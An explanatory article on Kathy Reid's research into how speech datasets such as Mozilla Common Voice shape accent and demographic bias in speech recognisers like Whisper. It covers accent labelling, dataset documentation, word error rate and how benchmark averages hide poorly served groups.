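# Kathy Reid on Speech Datasets and Bias in Speech Recognition

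## Speech data and Reid's first account of bias, 2017 to 2021

Kathy Reid is an Australian technologist who studies training data, the recordings and transcripts from which automatic speech recognition (ASR) software learns to turn speech into text. ASR runs in phones, cars and live captions, and it transcribes some people far more accurately than others. Reid argues that it works best for the people whose speech is in its training data. Much of her work concerns how companies and volunteers gather and describe the recordings, and who controls them.

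Reid studied languages and information systems at Deakin University and spent many years there in technology jobs. She then became Director of Developer Relations at Mycroft AI, a startup that made an open source voice assistant, according to Everything Open's *Speaker* (2026). The assistant often failed to wake when she spoke to it. In the Australian National University (ANU) School of Cybernetics' *PhD Spotlight*, she attributed this to training data from men with deeper voices and a particular accent. In 2019 she began a master's degree in applied cybernetics at ANU. She told State Library Victoria in a 2026 podcast that she had applied because two friends dared her to. She began her doctorate in 2020 and, alongside it, worked on voice data for Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, from May 2020, and for the chipmaker NVIDIA in 2021 and 2022, according to ANU School of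 Cybernetics' *Kathy Reid*. Reid (2026) announced in January 2026 that she had defended her thesis on dataset documentation. By March she had completed the degree and was head of applied AI and machine learning at Mozilla Data Collective, a platform where data owners share datasets on their own terms.

### How a recogniser learns, and how engineers score it

Early recognisers worked in two stages. An acoustic model identified phonemes, the small units of sound that distinguish one word from another, and a language model assembled them into words. In the ANU School of Cybernetics' *Are you listening to me?*, Reid says that around 2016 "end-to-end" systems began to convert sound to written characters without the phoneme stage.

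Training such a system requires recordings paired with transcripts. Software cuts each recording into slices a few hundredths of a second long and turns each slice into numbers that describe how much energy the sound has at each pitch. A neural network, in effect a very large adjustable formula, uses these numbers to give a probability for each possible character. The training program then computes a penalty, which is larger when the network gave the correct transcript a lower probability. It adjusts the network slightly to reduce the penalty and repeats the cycle over thousands of hours of speech. In many systems, a language model then chooses the character string that forms the most likely words from those that fit the sound.

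The penalty is an average over all the recordings, so each group of speakers counts in proportion to its share of them. If 95% of the recordings are in one accent and 5% in another, reducing the penalty on the common accent lowers the average nineteen times as much as the same reduction on the rare one. The network also has fewer examples of how speakers of the rare accent pronounce each word. A rare accent that closely resembles a common one is less affected, because much of what the network has learned carries over. Where little carries over, the network produces wrong characters and, as Reid explained to the ANU School of Cybernetics, the language model then builds wrong words from them.

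Engineers measure the damage as word error rate (WER):

WER = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of words the recogniser replaced, D the number it left out, I the number it added, and N the number the speaker said. The rate can exceed 100% because added words count as errors.

One of Reid's favourite caption errors illustrates the calculation. In 2021 the Chief Minister of the Australian Capital Territory congratulated the people of Canberra on following the pandemic rules. According to *Recording and transcript* (Reid, 2026), the caption turned his words "well done Canberrans" into "well done Ken Behrens". It substituted "Ken" for "Canberrans" and inserted "Behrens", so S = 1, D = 0, I = 1 and N = 3. The error rate is 2/3, or 67%, although two of the three spoken words were correct.

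Ken Behrens is a wildlife photographer in Madagascar, and Reid attributes the error to his name occurring more often in the training data than the word "Canberrans". She does not identify the captioning software or give counts, so this is a guess. If "Canberrans" was rare in the data, the software could also have combined a common first name with a known surname, even if the photographer's name never appeared there. In both explanations the software replaced a rare word with more familiar ones, so a lack of data on particular words can cause errors even for a speaker whose accent is well covered.

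Word error rate also counts a mistake in a name the same as a mistake in "and". Zhong and Bezzam (2026), in *Voice Code Bench joins the Open ASR Leaderboard*, compared two recognisers that both had error rates near 10% on the same workplace recordings. One preserved 87% of the important details, such as phone numbers and file paths, and the other preserved 79%.

Results from children's speech give some support to the idea that missing speakers cause errors. DrivenData, which runs data science competitions, assembled a large collection of transcribed English child speech, held a contest to build recognisers for it, and retrained the winning approaches on more data. According to DrivenData's *Speech Recognition for Early Learning*, the resulting models make about half as many errors as the leading open alternatives. The contest changed the design of the models as well as the data, so the improvement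 cannot be attributed to the data alone. The models also still made more errors on younger children's speech, with a word error rate of 31% for ages three and four and 5% for ages twelve and over.

### The shortage of 2017 and Common Voice

Reid told State Library Victoria that in 2017 a recogniser needed around 10,000 hours of transcribed speech to be at all accurate. Very little was open to the public. The one open dataset she recalls from that time, LibriSpeech, came from LibriVox, whose volunteers record free audiobooks of out-of-copyright books. Since the text of each book already existed, nobody had to transcribe the recordings.

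Researchers made LibriSpeech to train speech recognisers, by cutting up LibriVox audiobooks and matching them to the text. Reid often says that nobody intended it for speech recognition, which is true of LibriVox and its readers but not of these researchers. Her underlying point still holds, because the speakers were whoever had volunteered to read novels. Men and women were well balanced among them, but most had American accents.

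Mozilla began Common Voice in 2017 in response to the shortage. According to VentureBeat's *Mozilla updates Common Voice dataset with 1400 hours of speech*, the first release held 500 hours of English in 400,000 recordings from 20,000 volunteers, or about a minute and a half per person. Reid remembers that it also included Mandarin. She credits the release with making DeepSpeech, Mozilla's open source recogniser, possible. But 500 hours was a twentieth of what she says a recogniser needed, so DeepSpeech must also have relied heavily on other recordings. She recalls that DeepSpeech got eight or nine words in ten right, but she was more impressed that the same method of collection and training could be used for one language after another.

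Adding a language to Mozilla Common Voice starts with a request. Volunteers then translate the website and gather sentences, which must be in the public domain and shorter than 15 words. Two people must approve each sentence. Contributors record themselves reading the sentences, and other contributors listen to check that the words match. A clip with two votes in favour joins the validated data, while one with two votes against goes into a separate subset. The project tells reviewers not to reject a clip because the speaker's accent differs from their own. Without this rule, the checking would filter out the speakers the project was looking for. A new version of the dataset comes out every three months.

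The scripts people read from can sound dated, because many of the available public-domain sentences come from old books. Reid complains that they mention tenements and buggy carts, where a present-day speaker would mention computer memory. Mozilla has therefore added a second collection, in which people answer questions in their own words.

By 17 December 2025 the read-aloud collection held 38,932 hours in 289 languages, of which volunteers had validated 25,886, according to Mozilla Common Voice's *Release live* (2025). The June 2026 version added another 598 hours. Reid's figure of 350 languages, from March 2026, apparently counts every language the platform supports, including those without a read-aloud dataset yet. By then English had grown from 500 hours to 3,766, recorded by almost 100,000 speakers, according to Mozilla Data Collective's *Common Voice Scripted Speech 25.0* (2026). The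 collection is large for a volunteer project but small by industry standards. OpenAI first trained Whisper, the recogniser it released in 2022, on about 680,000 hours, more than seventeen times the size of the read-aloud collection in December 2025.

### Four causes

In September 2020, Reid gave an early account of why speech technology fails many people at PyCon AU, the Australian Python conference. In her abstract, in PyCon AU's *Ensuring Black voices matter* (2020), she notes that voice assistants are much less likely to recognise African American speakers correctly, and gives four reasons for this and similar failures.

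Reid's first reason is that companies make voice assistants for profit, so they favour languages that look lucrative, regardless of how many people speak them. Her second is that the big technology companies employ too narrow a range of people, and "diversity in developers leads to diversity in development". Her third is that the data is skewed, partly by how companies select speakers and partly by inequality. A company that gathers speech through its devices records only people who can afford a device and an internet connection. Reid later gives the example of the iPhone, whose users are richer than average. Her last reason is the labour that transcription requires. Recordings in many languages have no transcripts, and writing them takes so much time that linguists speak of a "transcription bottleneck".

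Of these reasons, the claim about developers has the least support in the abstract, because Reid gives no evidence that a more varied team builds a fairer recogniser. Her trouble with the Mycroft assistant suggests how a varied team might help, since people who test a product on their own voices will miss faults that appear only with other voices. But a varied team that trained on the same recordings would still get much the same recogniser, though it would be more likely to notice the faults.

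The account of labour has held up better, and Common Voice shows why. When contributors read from a script, nobody has to transcribe the recording, but somebody still has to listen and check it against the text. Jahani, Dawodi and Baktash (2026), in *From Scarcity to Scale*, followed the Common Voice data for Pashto, a language with more than 60 million speakers, mostly in Afghanistan and Pakistan. It grew from an hour and a half in mid-2023 to 2,769 hours in December 2025, which Reid credits to a grassroots campaign among Pashto speakers. Volunteers had validated only 976 of those hours, or 35%. Across the project, about a quarter of the read-aloud clips and 40% of the spontaneous ones had not yet been reviewed in mid-2026, according to Mozilla Common Voice's *Release live*. Spontaneous speech also has to be transcribed, because there is no script.

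Profit and hiring help explain whom companies record, while the recogniser has to learn from skewed recordings and missing transcripts. Volunteers can add recordings, but this does not change which products are profitable for a company to build. Reid pressed this point in a talk at the linux.conf.au conference a few months later. Reid (2021) wrote that commercial firms operate in "mostly white, Western markets" and that the open alternatives were weakening: Mozilla no longer actively supported Common Voice or DeepSpeech, and their future was unclear. She asked whether voice technology should be a public good, and called for investment in data and tools for neglected languages and for wider use of open source assistants. She also urged people to learn what their voice data is worth to companies before giving it away. Common Voice survived and came to depend entirely on philanthropic grants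 and donations.

### Icelandic, Kiswahili and the word "underserved"

Reid's usual example of the profit motive is that voice assistants offered more support for Icelandic, with 314,000 speakers, than for Kiswahili, with over 100 million in East Africa. "Why? Money," she wrote in the 2020 abstract. She named no assistant and gave no measure of support, so the comparison is hard to check.

She repeated it in 2026 and gave as her reason that Iceland has a much higher GDP than Kenya or Tanzania. That is wrong for total GDP, which is larger in both African countries, but right for GDP per person. She may have meant GDP per person, because a company selling devices or advertising cares how much each customer can spend.

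The larger difficulty is that the money was public. In 2019 Iceland's government began a five-year national language technology programme, with speech recognition as one of its main projects. A state that funds technology for such a small language is not doing it for profit. Money explains a good part of the difference between Icelandic and Kiswahili, but the example illustrates commercial motive poorly. It fits Reid's 2021 argument much better, because Iceland treated voice technology as a public good and was rich enough to pay for it.

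Kiswahili has since attracted outside funding too, which Reid puts at US$3.5 million in 2021. Mozilla Foundation's *Mozilla Common Voice adds 16 new languages and 4600 new hours* reports $3.4 million for work in East Africa from the Gates Foundation and the German and British development agencies GIZ and FCDO. Common Voice now collects both Kiswahili and Icelandic, and services have begun to appear. Gooey.AI's *Voice-based Farmer.AI* is a telephone assistant that gives Kenyan farmers advice in English and Swahili. It is a vendor's own demonstration, with no figures on how well it interprets callers' speech, so it does not show whether Kiswahili has caught up. National wealth is a poor guide to how much speech volunteers record in a language. In the same Mozilla announcement, Kinyarwanda, the main language of Rwanda, had 2,260 hours, more than twice as many as German.

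The comparison also explains a change in Reid's vocabulary. Engineers call a language with little data "low-resource", and Reid used the term herself in 2020 and 2021. By 2026 she had replaced it with "underserved". She objects that "low-resource" treats a language as a poor stock of capital, when technology ought to serve the language. The new word moves the fault from the speakers to the people who build the tools. CLEAR Global's *Collecting voice data for low-resource languages*, a guide for people who run recording projects, puts the number of people without access to voice technology at around four billion.

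The older term still has one advantage, because anyone can count hours of transcribed speech. It is harder to measure how well speakers are served, and more data does not guarantee that they are. Pashto is no longer short of recordings, but that alone does not give its speakers a recogniser that works well for them. English has more data than almost any other language, yet many people who speak it are underserved.

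## Who is recorded and how they are described, 2022 to 2023

A dataset can contain thousands of hours of recordings in a language and still leave out whole groups of its speakers. To see who is missing, engineers need metadata, the information attached to each recording. Common Voice volunteers can state their age, gender and accent, though many leave the fields blank. Reid's *Mozilla Common Voice* is a series of charts of these answers for every language in the project. She began it in June 2022 with version 9 of the dataset and has since extended it to version 24. She told State Library Victoria that in most languages the recordings come mainly from younger people and from men. The exceptions she could recall were Japanese and some southern African languages.

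The project's own statistics support her account for English. In version 11, from September 2022, men had recorded 45% of the clips and women 15%, according to Common Voice's *release stats* (2022). People in their teens and twenties had recorded 30%, and people aged sixty or over 5%. But 37% of the clips came from people who gave no gender, and the balance among them could be quite different. German was more lopsided in early 2023, with 59% of clips from men and 8% from women, according to sanchit-gandhi's *common_voice_13_0 / release_stats.py* (2023), a copy of the release statistics. Kiswahili is another exception to the pattern, with 37% of the clips in version 23 from women and 34% from men, according to Common Voice's *Scripted Speech 23.0 - Swahili*.

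All these percentages count clips rather than people, so a few volunteers who record many clips can shift them, and they mean very little in a small dataset. In the 2024 Common Voice forum thread *Common Voice 18 is here*, Reid noted that Icelandic had the longest average clip of any language and suggested that this was because Icelandic words are long. Another member pointed out that the Icelandic data consisted of 40 recordings by four people.

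### Catalan

In the same thread, Reid singled out Catalan, which appeared to have the highest share of recordings by people in their forties and older. She later added that men and women are much better balanced in Catalan than in most languages. By March 2026, Catalan had 3,891 hours from 36,911 speakers, according to Mozilla Data Collective, slightly more than English.

Reid attributes the pattern to Spain's long suppression of Catalan, which meant a younger generation never learned it, and to the later independence movement, which gave its speakers a strong reason to record. The influence of the independence movement is plausible, but the suppression fits the dates badly. The dictatorship that drove Catalan out of schools ended in 1975, and schools in Catalonia have taught mainly in Catalan since the 1980s, so the people who missed learning it at school are now old. Recruitment may explain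 more. The Catalan team that set out to collect 2,000 hours treated a spread of ages, genders and accents as essential from the start, which would also account for the gender balance.

She also took the low number of recordings per contributor, around 80, as a sign that the Catalan speakers were diverse. English does better by that measure, with an average of 26 clips per person in March 2026, compared with 73 in Catalan. Contributions can also be very uneven even when the average is low, and a forum member mentioned one person who had recorded more than 131,000 sentences.

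### Existing labels for accents

Accent is harder to put on a form than age. It also matters more for testing, since an engineer who wants to know whether a recogniser fails Scottish speakers needs recordings that somebody has labelled as Scottish. Reid and Williams (2023), in *Common Voice and Accent Choice*, therefore began by surveying the labels that existing datasets used. (Elizabeth Williams was Reid's colleague at ANU.)

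Reid and Williams examined twelve open datasets. Five had no accent information, including LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobooks. VoxCeleb, drawn from YouTube, gave only a country. A few gave much more detail, such as the Corpus of Regional African American Language, which listed each speaker's city, education and occupation. Reid and Williams also wrote to ten commercial suppliers. The three that replied said they labelled speakers by country or region, as each client specified.

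None of the open datasets used a published standard for accents, so an engineer pooling them would have to translate one set of labels into another. One existing standard, BCP-47, has codes such as "en-AU", which means English as spoken in Australia. But that code covers both a recent migrant and a person whose family has spoken English there for generations, and a recogniser may perform very differently on the two. Even a single region can be too broad a label. In *Evaluating the role of self-description in demarcating accents*, Cole and Strycharczuk distinguished three accents among 186 people from southeast England by how they pronounced diphthongs, the gliding vowels in words such as "face".

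### Letting speakers describe themselves

Common Voice originally offered a fixed list of accents, and anyone who wanted to add one had to submit a change through GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Mozilla then added a free-text box, so volunteers could choose from the list or describe as many accents as they wanted. Reid and Williams used the answers to find out how people would label their own accents.

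Accounts differ on the date of the change. Mozilla Foundation's *Languages and Common Voice* announced it for December 2021, while Reid and Williams put it in mid-2022. Reid gave 2022 again in a conference tutorial, *Make Whisper speak Australian with Mozilla Data Collective speech datasets* (2026), but said 2024 in a lecture two months later. The feature cannot have begun in 2024, because version 11 already contained free-text answers in September 2022. She may have been thinking of a later stage of her doctoral work.

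Reid and Williams started from the English recordings that other volunteers had validated and kept the speakers who had given an accent. This left 14,822 people, about 18% of everyone who had recorded English by then. One wrote "Indian with a tinge of an RP accent". RP is Received Pronunciation, the accent traditionally associated with educated speakers in the south of England. The researchers split the phrase into three items, classing "Indian" as a place, "Received Pronunciation" as both a named accent and a register (a way of speaking tied to a social situation), and "tinge" as a marker of strength. They then linked every pair of items from the same person, in this case Indian with RP, Indian with tinge, and RP with tinge.

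They also merged different wordings for the same accent, such as about ten ways of writing "Midwestern United States", and machine-translated answers in French and Ukrainian. This left 164 distinct accents with 297 links between them, which they drew as a map of circles joined by lines. Sixteen accents came from the old list, and speakers supplied the other 148.

Seven of the 164 fell under two headings, so the categories add up to 171:

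| What the label describes | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Place | 112 | Midwestern United States, European, London |
| First or second language | 13 | non-native speaker |
| Register | 12 | academic, educated |
| Strength | 10 | mild, little bit |
| Voice quality | 7 | sultry, sassy |
| Named accent | 6 | Received Pronunciation |
| Details of pronunciation | 5 | heavy consonants |
| Mixed or changing accent | 4 | variable, International English |
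| Uncertainty, or a physical change | 2 | |

Place labels make up 68% of the 164 accents. All sixteen accents on the list were place labels, as were about two thirds of those that people wrote themselves. The rest show more about what a list of countries leaves out. People tended to play their accents down, with words like "mild" and "little bit". Eight called themselves non-native speakers and five said that English was their second language, which suggests that native speakers consider their own status too ordinary to mention.

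The method loses some of what people said. The volunteer who described a tinge of RP meant that the RP was slight, but once "tinge" is a separate item linked to both "Indian" and "RP", nobody can tell which accent it qualifies. The method also counts items that aren't accents, such as "tinge" and "sultry", in the figure of 164.

Reid and Williams were most surprised by labels broader than a single country. Six people wrote "European", six "Slavic" and five "Eastern European", often without also naming a nation. Reid and Williams speculated that history and current conflicts made some speakers reluctant to claim a national identity, but called the evidence weak. In her 2026 lecture, Reid made a stronger claim, saying that people "often" describe their accent as Eastern European rather than Russian, and that this shows links between language, power and geopolitics. Five people out of nearly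 15,000 are too few to support that claim. Speakers might also use the label because they have heard it from English listeners who cannot tell Polish from Russian.

These figures all come from the February 2023 preprint. The published paper repeated the analysis on version 13 and added Kiswahili, according to Reid's forum post *Common Voice and accent choice*. It again found mostly national labels alongside a more varied set, and concluded that the categories were useful beyond English. In the 2026 lecture, Reid spoke of about 285 accents, reduced from 15,000 "unique representations". A later version of the dataset or a finer grouping could explain the increase to 285, but she mentioned neither. The 15,000 is probably the earlier count of contributors, rounded up. If so, there were fewer than 15,000 different descriptions, since many contributors would have picked the same few items from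 the list.

### Unchecked labels and the risk of profiling

These labels come from volunteers with free time, a computer and some technical confidence, so they may be a poor guide to how English speakers in general describe themselves. The fixed list also stayed on the page beside the free-text box, and Reid and Williams thought it had probably influenced what people wrote. To measure this, Mozilla would have to show some volunteers a page without the list and compare their answers with everyone else's.

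Two volunteers confirm that a clip matches its sentence, but nobody checks the speaker's description of their accent. Cole and Strycharczuk note that it is not known how reliably people define their own accent. This matters more for testing a recogniser than for studying how people see themselves. If people who sound alike choose different labels, or people who sound different choose the same one, error rates calculated for each label will blur the differences that the engineer is looking for.

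Better labels are also risky because they can be used to train software that sorts people by accent. Reid and Williams cite recent work on recognising Turkish accents, whose main purpose was to help police identify suspects. Call centres, which already infer callers' moods, could also start guessing their class or origin. Reid and Williams argue that the value of detecting bias outweighs these possible abuses, and that Common Voice contributors know what their recordings are for and choose their own labels.

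In 2023 the authors hoped their categories would help engineers reduce bias, but acknowledged that nobody had shown this conclusively. Reid later used the labels to test Whisper, which gave that hope some support. Volunteers' control over their own labels is a weaker defence of labelling accents, because a classifier trained on people who chose to state their accent can then be used to sort people who never agreed to it. Mozilla's terms forbid users of the data from working out who a speaker is, but this offers little protection because software can guess a person's accent without identifying them.

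### What documentation leaves out

Engineers also need a way to find out what a dataset contains before they train on it. In *Right the docs*, Reid and Williams (2023) studied dataset documentation, the written description of what a dataset holds, how its makers collected it and what it is for. They interviewed 13 people in seven countries who worked with voice data or something closely related. They also scored the documentation of nine speech datasets on 41 elements, from file formats to the speakers' education.

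One interviewee had worked with a popular dataset for some time and thought they knew it, but noticed that every voice was North American only when they listened to the recordings. The dataset's makers had said so plainly in their academic paper, but the interviewee had not picked it up from the other documentation. Listening is impractical for large datasets, however. Another interviewee asked how one person could check 100,000 hours of speech, which would take 34 years at eight hours a day.

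The scores show a similar gap. Documentation was good on files and poor on people:

| Element | Datasets out of nine |
|---|---|
| Summary of the dataset | 9 |
| Total hours of speech | 9 |
| Speakers' gender | 8 |
| Standard code for the language | 5 |
| Speakers' accent | 2 |
| Speakers' age | 1 |
| Speakers' nationality | 1 |
| Speakers' education | 0 |
| Statement of biases | 0 |
| Statement of limitations | 0 |

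The count of eight datasets for gender is generous, because two had the information in a related paper and a third had only one speaker. Common Voice was the only one of the nine to cover accent, age and gender, but its documentation also had no statement of biases or limitations. Reid disclosed that she had a research partnership with Mozilla at the time, which did not fund the work.

How much these gaps harm practitioners depends on how they get data, which Reid and Williams described using four roles. Chefs make a dataset to a specification, such as set percentages of each accent. Diners order data from companies. Scavengers look for free data because they cannot pay. One Scavenger, who had been quoted tens of thousands of dollars, supplied the name and the idea for the scheme. Hoarders store recordings that their business produces anyway, in case they prove useful. Diners can specify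 the mix of accents when they order, but Scavengers have to take what exists and rely on the documentation to know what it contains. Missing descriptions therefore do the most harm to people building open alternatives to commercial products.

Poor documentation also spreads when people copy existing datasets. One practitioner had copied the structure of a dataset without much thought because it was common and well known. If that dataset had no field for accent, the new one would not have one either.

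The sample was small, at thirteen people and nine datasets, and the authors planned a larger survey to test their findings. They recorded whether each piece of information was present, but not how accurate or clear it was. They also did not test whether better documentation produces a fairer recogniser. An engineer who reads that a dataset has only North American voices may still use it if there is no alternative or no budget for more. Reid's thesis treats documentation as a "leverage point" for better speech technology, in the words of Reid's announcement. The least tested part of that idea is whether knowing a dataset's limits changes what engineers do.

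### Four proposals and a dispute over automation

Reid and Williams's first proposal was a single format for describing speech datasets. Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues had just published one, called augmented datasheets, which Reid and Williams welcomed but thought insufficient. The second was software that fills in missing descriptions. The third was a set of shared categories for accent, language background, subject matter and recording conditions, so that engineers could combine datasets. The fourth was incentives. Journals could refuse papers whose datasets lack documentation, and sharing sites could refuse the datasets themselves. Hugging Face, a large dataset-sharing site, displayed datasheets but didn't require anyone to complete them. Its datasheet for Common Voice omitted the dataset's limitations.

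Reid and Williams's contentious proposal was to use classifiers, programs that guess a speaker's gender, age or accent from the sound, on datasets whose makers never asked speakers for these details. Timnit Gebru and colleagues, who proposed datasheets for datasets in general, had warned against automating them, because writing one makes people think about what they are collecting. As a compromise, Reid and Williams proposed that makers reflect while they build new datasets and that software help with old ones. They accepted that the software's guesses would be less accurate, and that police could use the same programs.

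For old datasets the compromise is reasonable, since the time for reflection has passed and the speakers often can't be reached. Accuracy is a bigger problem than the paper acknowledges. A classifier needs labelled examples of an accent to learn it, so it will probably do worst on accents that few datasets include, which are the ones an engineer most needs to find. The proposal is also in tension with the other paper, which values free text because it lets speakers describe themselves instead of having a label imposed on them.

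### Speaker categories in 2026

The argument over categories has since widened from accent to gender. In 2024, Common Voice added new gender options, and Reid noticed that some of the first data to use them was in Uyghur, tagged "do not wish to say". She thought this telling, given the region's politics, but said she would need more evidence to connect the tags to the politics.

Sheppard, Ovalle and colleagues (2026), in *Queer inclusion in speech datasets*, examined six English datasets that researchers use, or could use, to compare how well recognisers work for different groups. Transgender and non-binary people made up between 0% and 1.4% of the speakers, too few to measure whether recognisers work less well for them. Common Voice version 22 had 94,911 English speakers, and none had chosen "transgender" or "non-binary", although the form offered both. The true number is surely higher,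 because people can leave the field blank. The wording of the options may also matter. In 2022, 2% of English clips came from people who had chosen "other", which is not among the four options that Sheppard and colleagues list.

They partly blame the form, which makes people choose one of "male", "female", "transgender" and "non-binary", so a transgender man can't also be recorded as male. Free text, which Reid recommends for accents, would remove that problem, but it doesn't recruit people by itself. The Edinburgh accents dataset let speakers describe their gender in their own words, and one person in 122 gave a label that the researchers counted.

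Sheppard and colleagues argue that open calls for volunteers work badly for people who take a risk by identifying themselves. They also doubt that strict gender categories are necessary, and warn that labelled voices could help software pick out queer people, a danger similar to the one Reid and Williams had accepted for accents. But without some label, nobody can check for unequal treatment. Sheppard and colleagues cite an earlier test on Common Voice data in which every recogniser did worse on speakers who had chosen "other" as their gender. The researchers who ran it called the result preliminary because there were only 8 to 86 such speakers per language.

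For two smaller collections, by contrast, researchers who belonged to the community recruited speakers through personal contacts and social media and let them describe their gender freely. Anyone who wants the recordings from one of these, the Mid-Atlantic Gender Expansive Speech Corpus, must first meet the lead researcher and explain how the recordings will be used. The corpus has 14 speakers, enough for close study of individual voices but far too few for a reliable error rate.

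## Testing Whisper by accent, and what benchmarks hide, 2022 to 2026

OpenAI released Whisper while Reid was working on her doctorate. She told the ANU School of Cybernetics that Whisper had been evaluated on different languages but not on particular accents. Reid said in her 2026 lecture that languages are "not monoliths"; she speaks English differently from Geordies, the people of Newcastle in northern England. With the accent labels in Common Voice, she could test Whisper on one accent at a time.

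### Reid's results

Reid had finished the test by January 2025. The biography accompanying her conference talk *The Token Wars* (Reid, 2025) says only that Whisper was "much less accurate for many spoken accents". A few months later she told the ANU School of Cybernetics that it did poorly on Scottish English and many Asian accents. In the 2026 lecture she said that Whisper does very well on Australian English and even better on New Zealand English, but "fails abysmally" on Malaysian, Singaporean and Thai accents.

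Only these summaries are public. They don't include error rates, the number of recordings for each accent, or the version of Whisper used. The Australian National University's list of her research output does not include a thesis.

The version matters because OpenAI released Whisper in several sizes. In tests on established collections of Scottish and Nigerian English, the larger models made fewer errors, and Whisper could cope with both varieties. In January 2026, Reid ran a tutorial on adapting Whisper to Australian voices, for people whose home assistants run smaller models on modest hardware. In the abstract, she warns that this software "doesn't always get it right, especially if you speak Australian", so her praise for Whisper's Australian English probably applies to a larger version.

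Sample size could matter even more. About 700 Common Voice speakers have reported an Australian accent. If only a handful reported a Thai accent, one bad microphone could change the result. Whisper's language setting could also matter. Unless the user specifies a language, Whisper predicts it before transcribing. If it misidentified Malaysian English as Malay, it would output Malay words and get nearly everything wrong. Reid does not say whether she set the language.

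Other researchers have found a similar pattern. In *Evaluating OpenAI's Whisper ASR*, Graham and Roll (2024) found that Whisper was more accurate on American English than on British or Australian English, and on native accents than on non-native ones. This is compatible with Reid's result for Australian English, since she did not say how it compared with American English.

### How an average hides a group

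Suppose that 90% of the words in a test come from speakers of a common accent, with a word error rate of 5%, and 10% from speakers of a rare accent, with an error rate of 30%. The overall score is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 30% = 7.5%. The table shows what happens to it when the recogniser changes:

| | Common accent | Rare accent | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original recogniser | 5% | 30% | 7.5% |
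| Common accent improves | 3% | 30% | 5.7% |
| Rare accent improves instead | 5% | 12% | 5.7% |
| Common accent improves, rare accent worsens | 3% | 48% | 7.5% |

In the second row the score falls by almost a quarter, although speakers of the rare accent have gained nothing. To get the same improvement from the rare accent alone, engineers would have to cut its error rate by 18 points instead of 2. In the last row, nearly half of the rare group's words are wrong, yet the score is the same as at the start. An engineer judged on the overall score has little reason to work on the rare accent, and may not notice if a new version recognizes it less accurately.

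Much of the field compares recognisers by scores of this kind. According to *AfriSpeech-MultiBench* (2025), which introduces tests for African-accented English, the public Open ASR Leaderboard ranks recognisers on collections that include LibriSpeech, TED talks, company earnings calls and Common Voice.

Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots*, counted the English tests that developers reported for ten families of speech recognisers. Only 12 of the 61 tests used recordings chosen to cover several accents. OpenAI did better than most, using such recordings in 4 of its 14 tests of Whisper, so Reid's complaint is slightly unfair to it. Meta used them in none of its five tests of Omnilingual, which it released in November 2025.

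But even a test with many accents hides differences in accuracy between them if the developer reports only one figure. Meta gave an earlier recogniser, MMS, a single score for the whole of Common Voice. Speakers with minority accents are a small part of the English recordings and a much smaller part of the full collection, so their errors could hardly affect the result.

### "Which Spanish?"

Reporting results by accent requires somebody to decide which varieties count. During her doctorate, Reid worked for a large, unnamed company and had to find recordings for a speech recognition project. The requirements listed English, Japanese and Spanish. When she asked which Spanish, she got "a bit of a blank look", she told State Library Victoria. Spanish varies within Spain and across Latin America, and speakers in Miami and Texas often mix it with English. A team that orders "Spanish" will get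 whichever variety is easiest to collect, and if it orders its test recordings the same way, the test won't show which varieties are missing.

The label "Australian" has the same weakness, because a recogniser could do very well on Australian English overall and still fail Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander speakers. In *Designing Speech Technologies for Australian Aboriginal English*, Hutchinson, Rodríguez Louro and colleagues (2025) describe varieties of English that Indigenous communities developed after forced contact with English speakers. These varieties, they write, are widely used but poorly supported by language technology. Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people interviewed for the University of Western Australia's *‘We gotta act white’* said that voice technology works well only for white people, and that they feel pressure to speak "whitefella way" to use it.

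However, interviews can't show whether an error comes from accent or vocabulary. One woman, Tina, could not get a device to play "Bindi Bindi", a song by the Aboriginal artist Gina Williams. The cause may have been her accent, or the title may have been missing from the device's vocabulary. Reid gives a clearer example of missing vocabulary. For a long time, Whisper transcribed "Eora nation", the name of the Aboriginal people of the Sydney area, as "urination". Like the mistake over "Canberrans", this could happen to a speaker with any accent.

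### Read speech and mixed languages

Reid's test used people reading sentences aloud. Speakers with different accents read from the same pool of sentences, so differences in error rates between accents are less likely to come from word choice. But read speech leaves out much of what makes ordinary speech difficult to recognise. A recogniser can do well on Common Voice's dated sentences without being able to follow modern slang. Reid gives the example of an Australian sentence that begins "there's been a bingle at Broady", meaning a minor car crash in the Melbourne suburb of Broadmeadows.

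Conversation is harder to transcribe automatically than read speech, and probably more so when the speaker is using a second language. Graham and Roll found that Whisper did better on read speech. *Beyond WER* (2026), a study of accented conversation, cites earlier findings that fillers such as "um" make up 5–10% of spontaneous speech, that language learners use them more than twice as often as native speakers, and that Whisper correctly transcribes only 56% of disfluent words. Tests on read sentences will therefore tend to understate the gap in accuracy between native and second-language speakers in practice.

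Reid told her 2026 audience that speech recognition now has an error rate below 3%. That is about right for the easiest material. Whisper's error rate was 2.7% on clean recordings of Americans reading aloud, but 19.7% on the Edinburgh accents dataset, which consists of conversations in many varieties of English. Accent explains only part of the difference, because the speakers in the second test were also conversing rather than reading.

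Many people also use more than one language in a sentence, which linguists call code-switching. Reid mentions Singlish, in which Singaporeans mix English with Malay, Tamil and varieties of Chinese, and Sheng, a mixture of Kiswahili and English spoken in Nairobi. A test organised by language has no obvious place for either. Code-switching is unlikely to explain Whisper's failure on Singaporean accents in her test, though, because the speakers were reading English sentences chosen for them. Whisper might do even worse on their ordinary conversation.

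### Sixteen recognisers over four years

Metzger and colleagues tested whether accent gaps shrink as developers train larger models on more speech. They used 16 recognisers released between October 2021 and November 2025, including Mozilla's DeepSpeech, three versions of Whisper, and recent models from NVIDIA, Google and Meta. They ran each one on eight sets of recordings that the developers had not used in their own evaluations. In each set, they found the accent with the highest average error rate and subtracted a standard accent's error rate from that accent's rate. The standard accent was mainstream American English in seven sets and southern British English in the other.

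The average gap ranged from 9 percentage points, between Irish and southern British speakers, to 26 points, between Vietnamese and American speakers reading from *The Little Prince*. The gap narrowed significantly over time in only two of the eight sets. In one, the recogniser that did best on Vietnamese speakers still had a gap of 10 points. In the other, which compared Irish and southern British speakers, the gap grew again with each of the last few releases and ended at its four-year average.

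Some newer recognisers were much worse than older ones on particular accents. The largest drop in accuracy was between a version of Whisper and MMS, which Meta designed to cover more than a thousand languages. On one set of short sentences, MMS's error rate was 65 points higher for people whose first language was Nkore, spoken in Uganda. NVIDIA's Canary-Qwen, which has an error rate of about 5% on the Open ASR Leaderboard, also did 10 points worse on Nkore speakers than an earlier version of Whisper. The setbacks for American English were much smaller, as one would expect from the arithmetic above if developers mainly watch the overall score.

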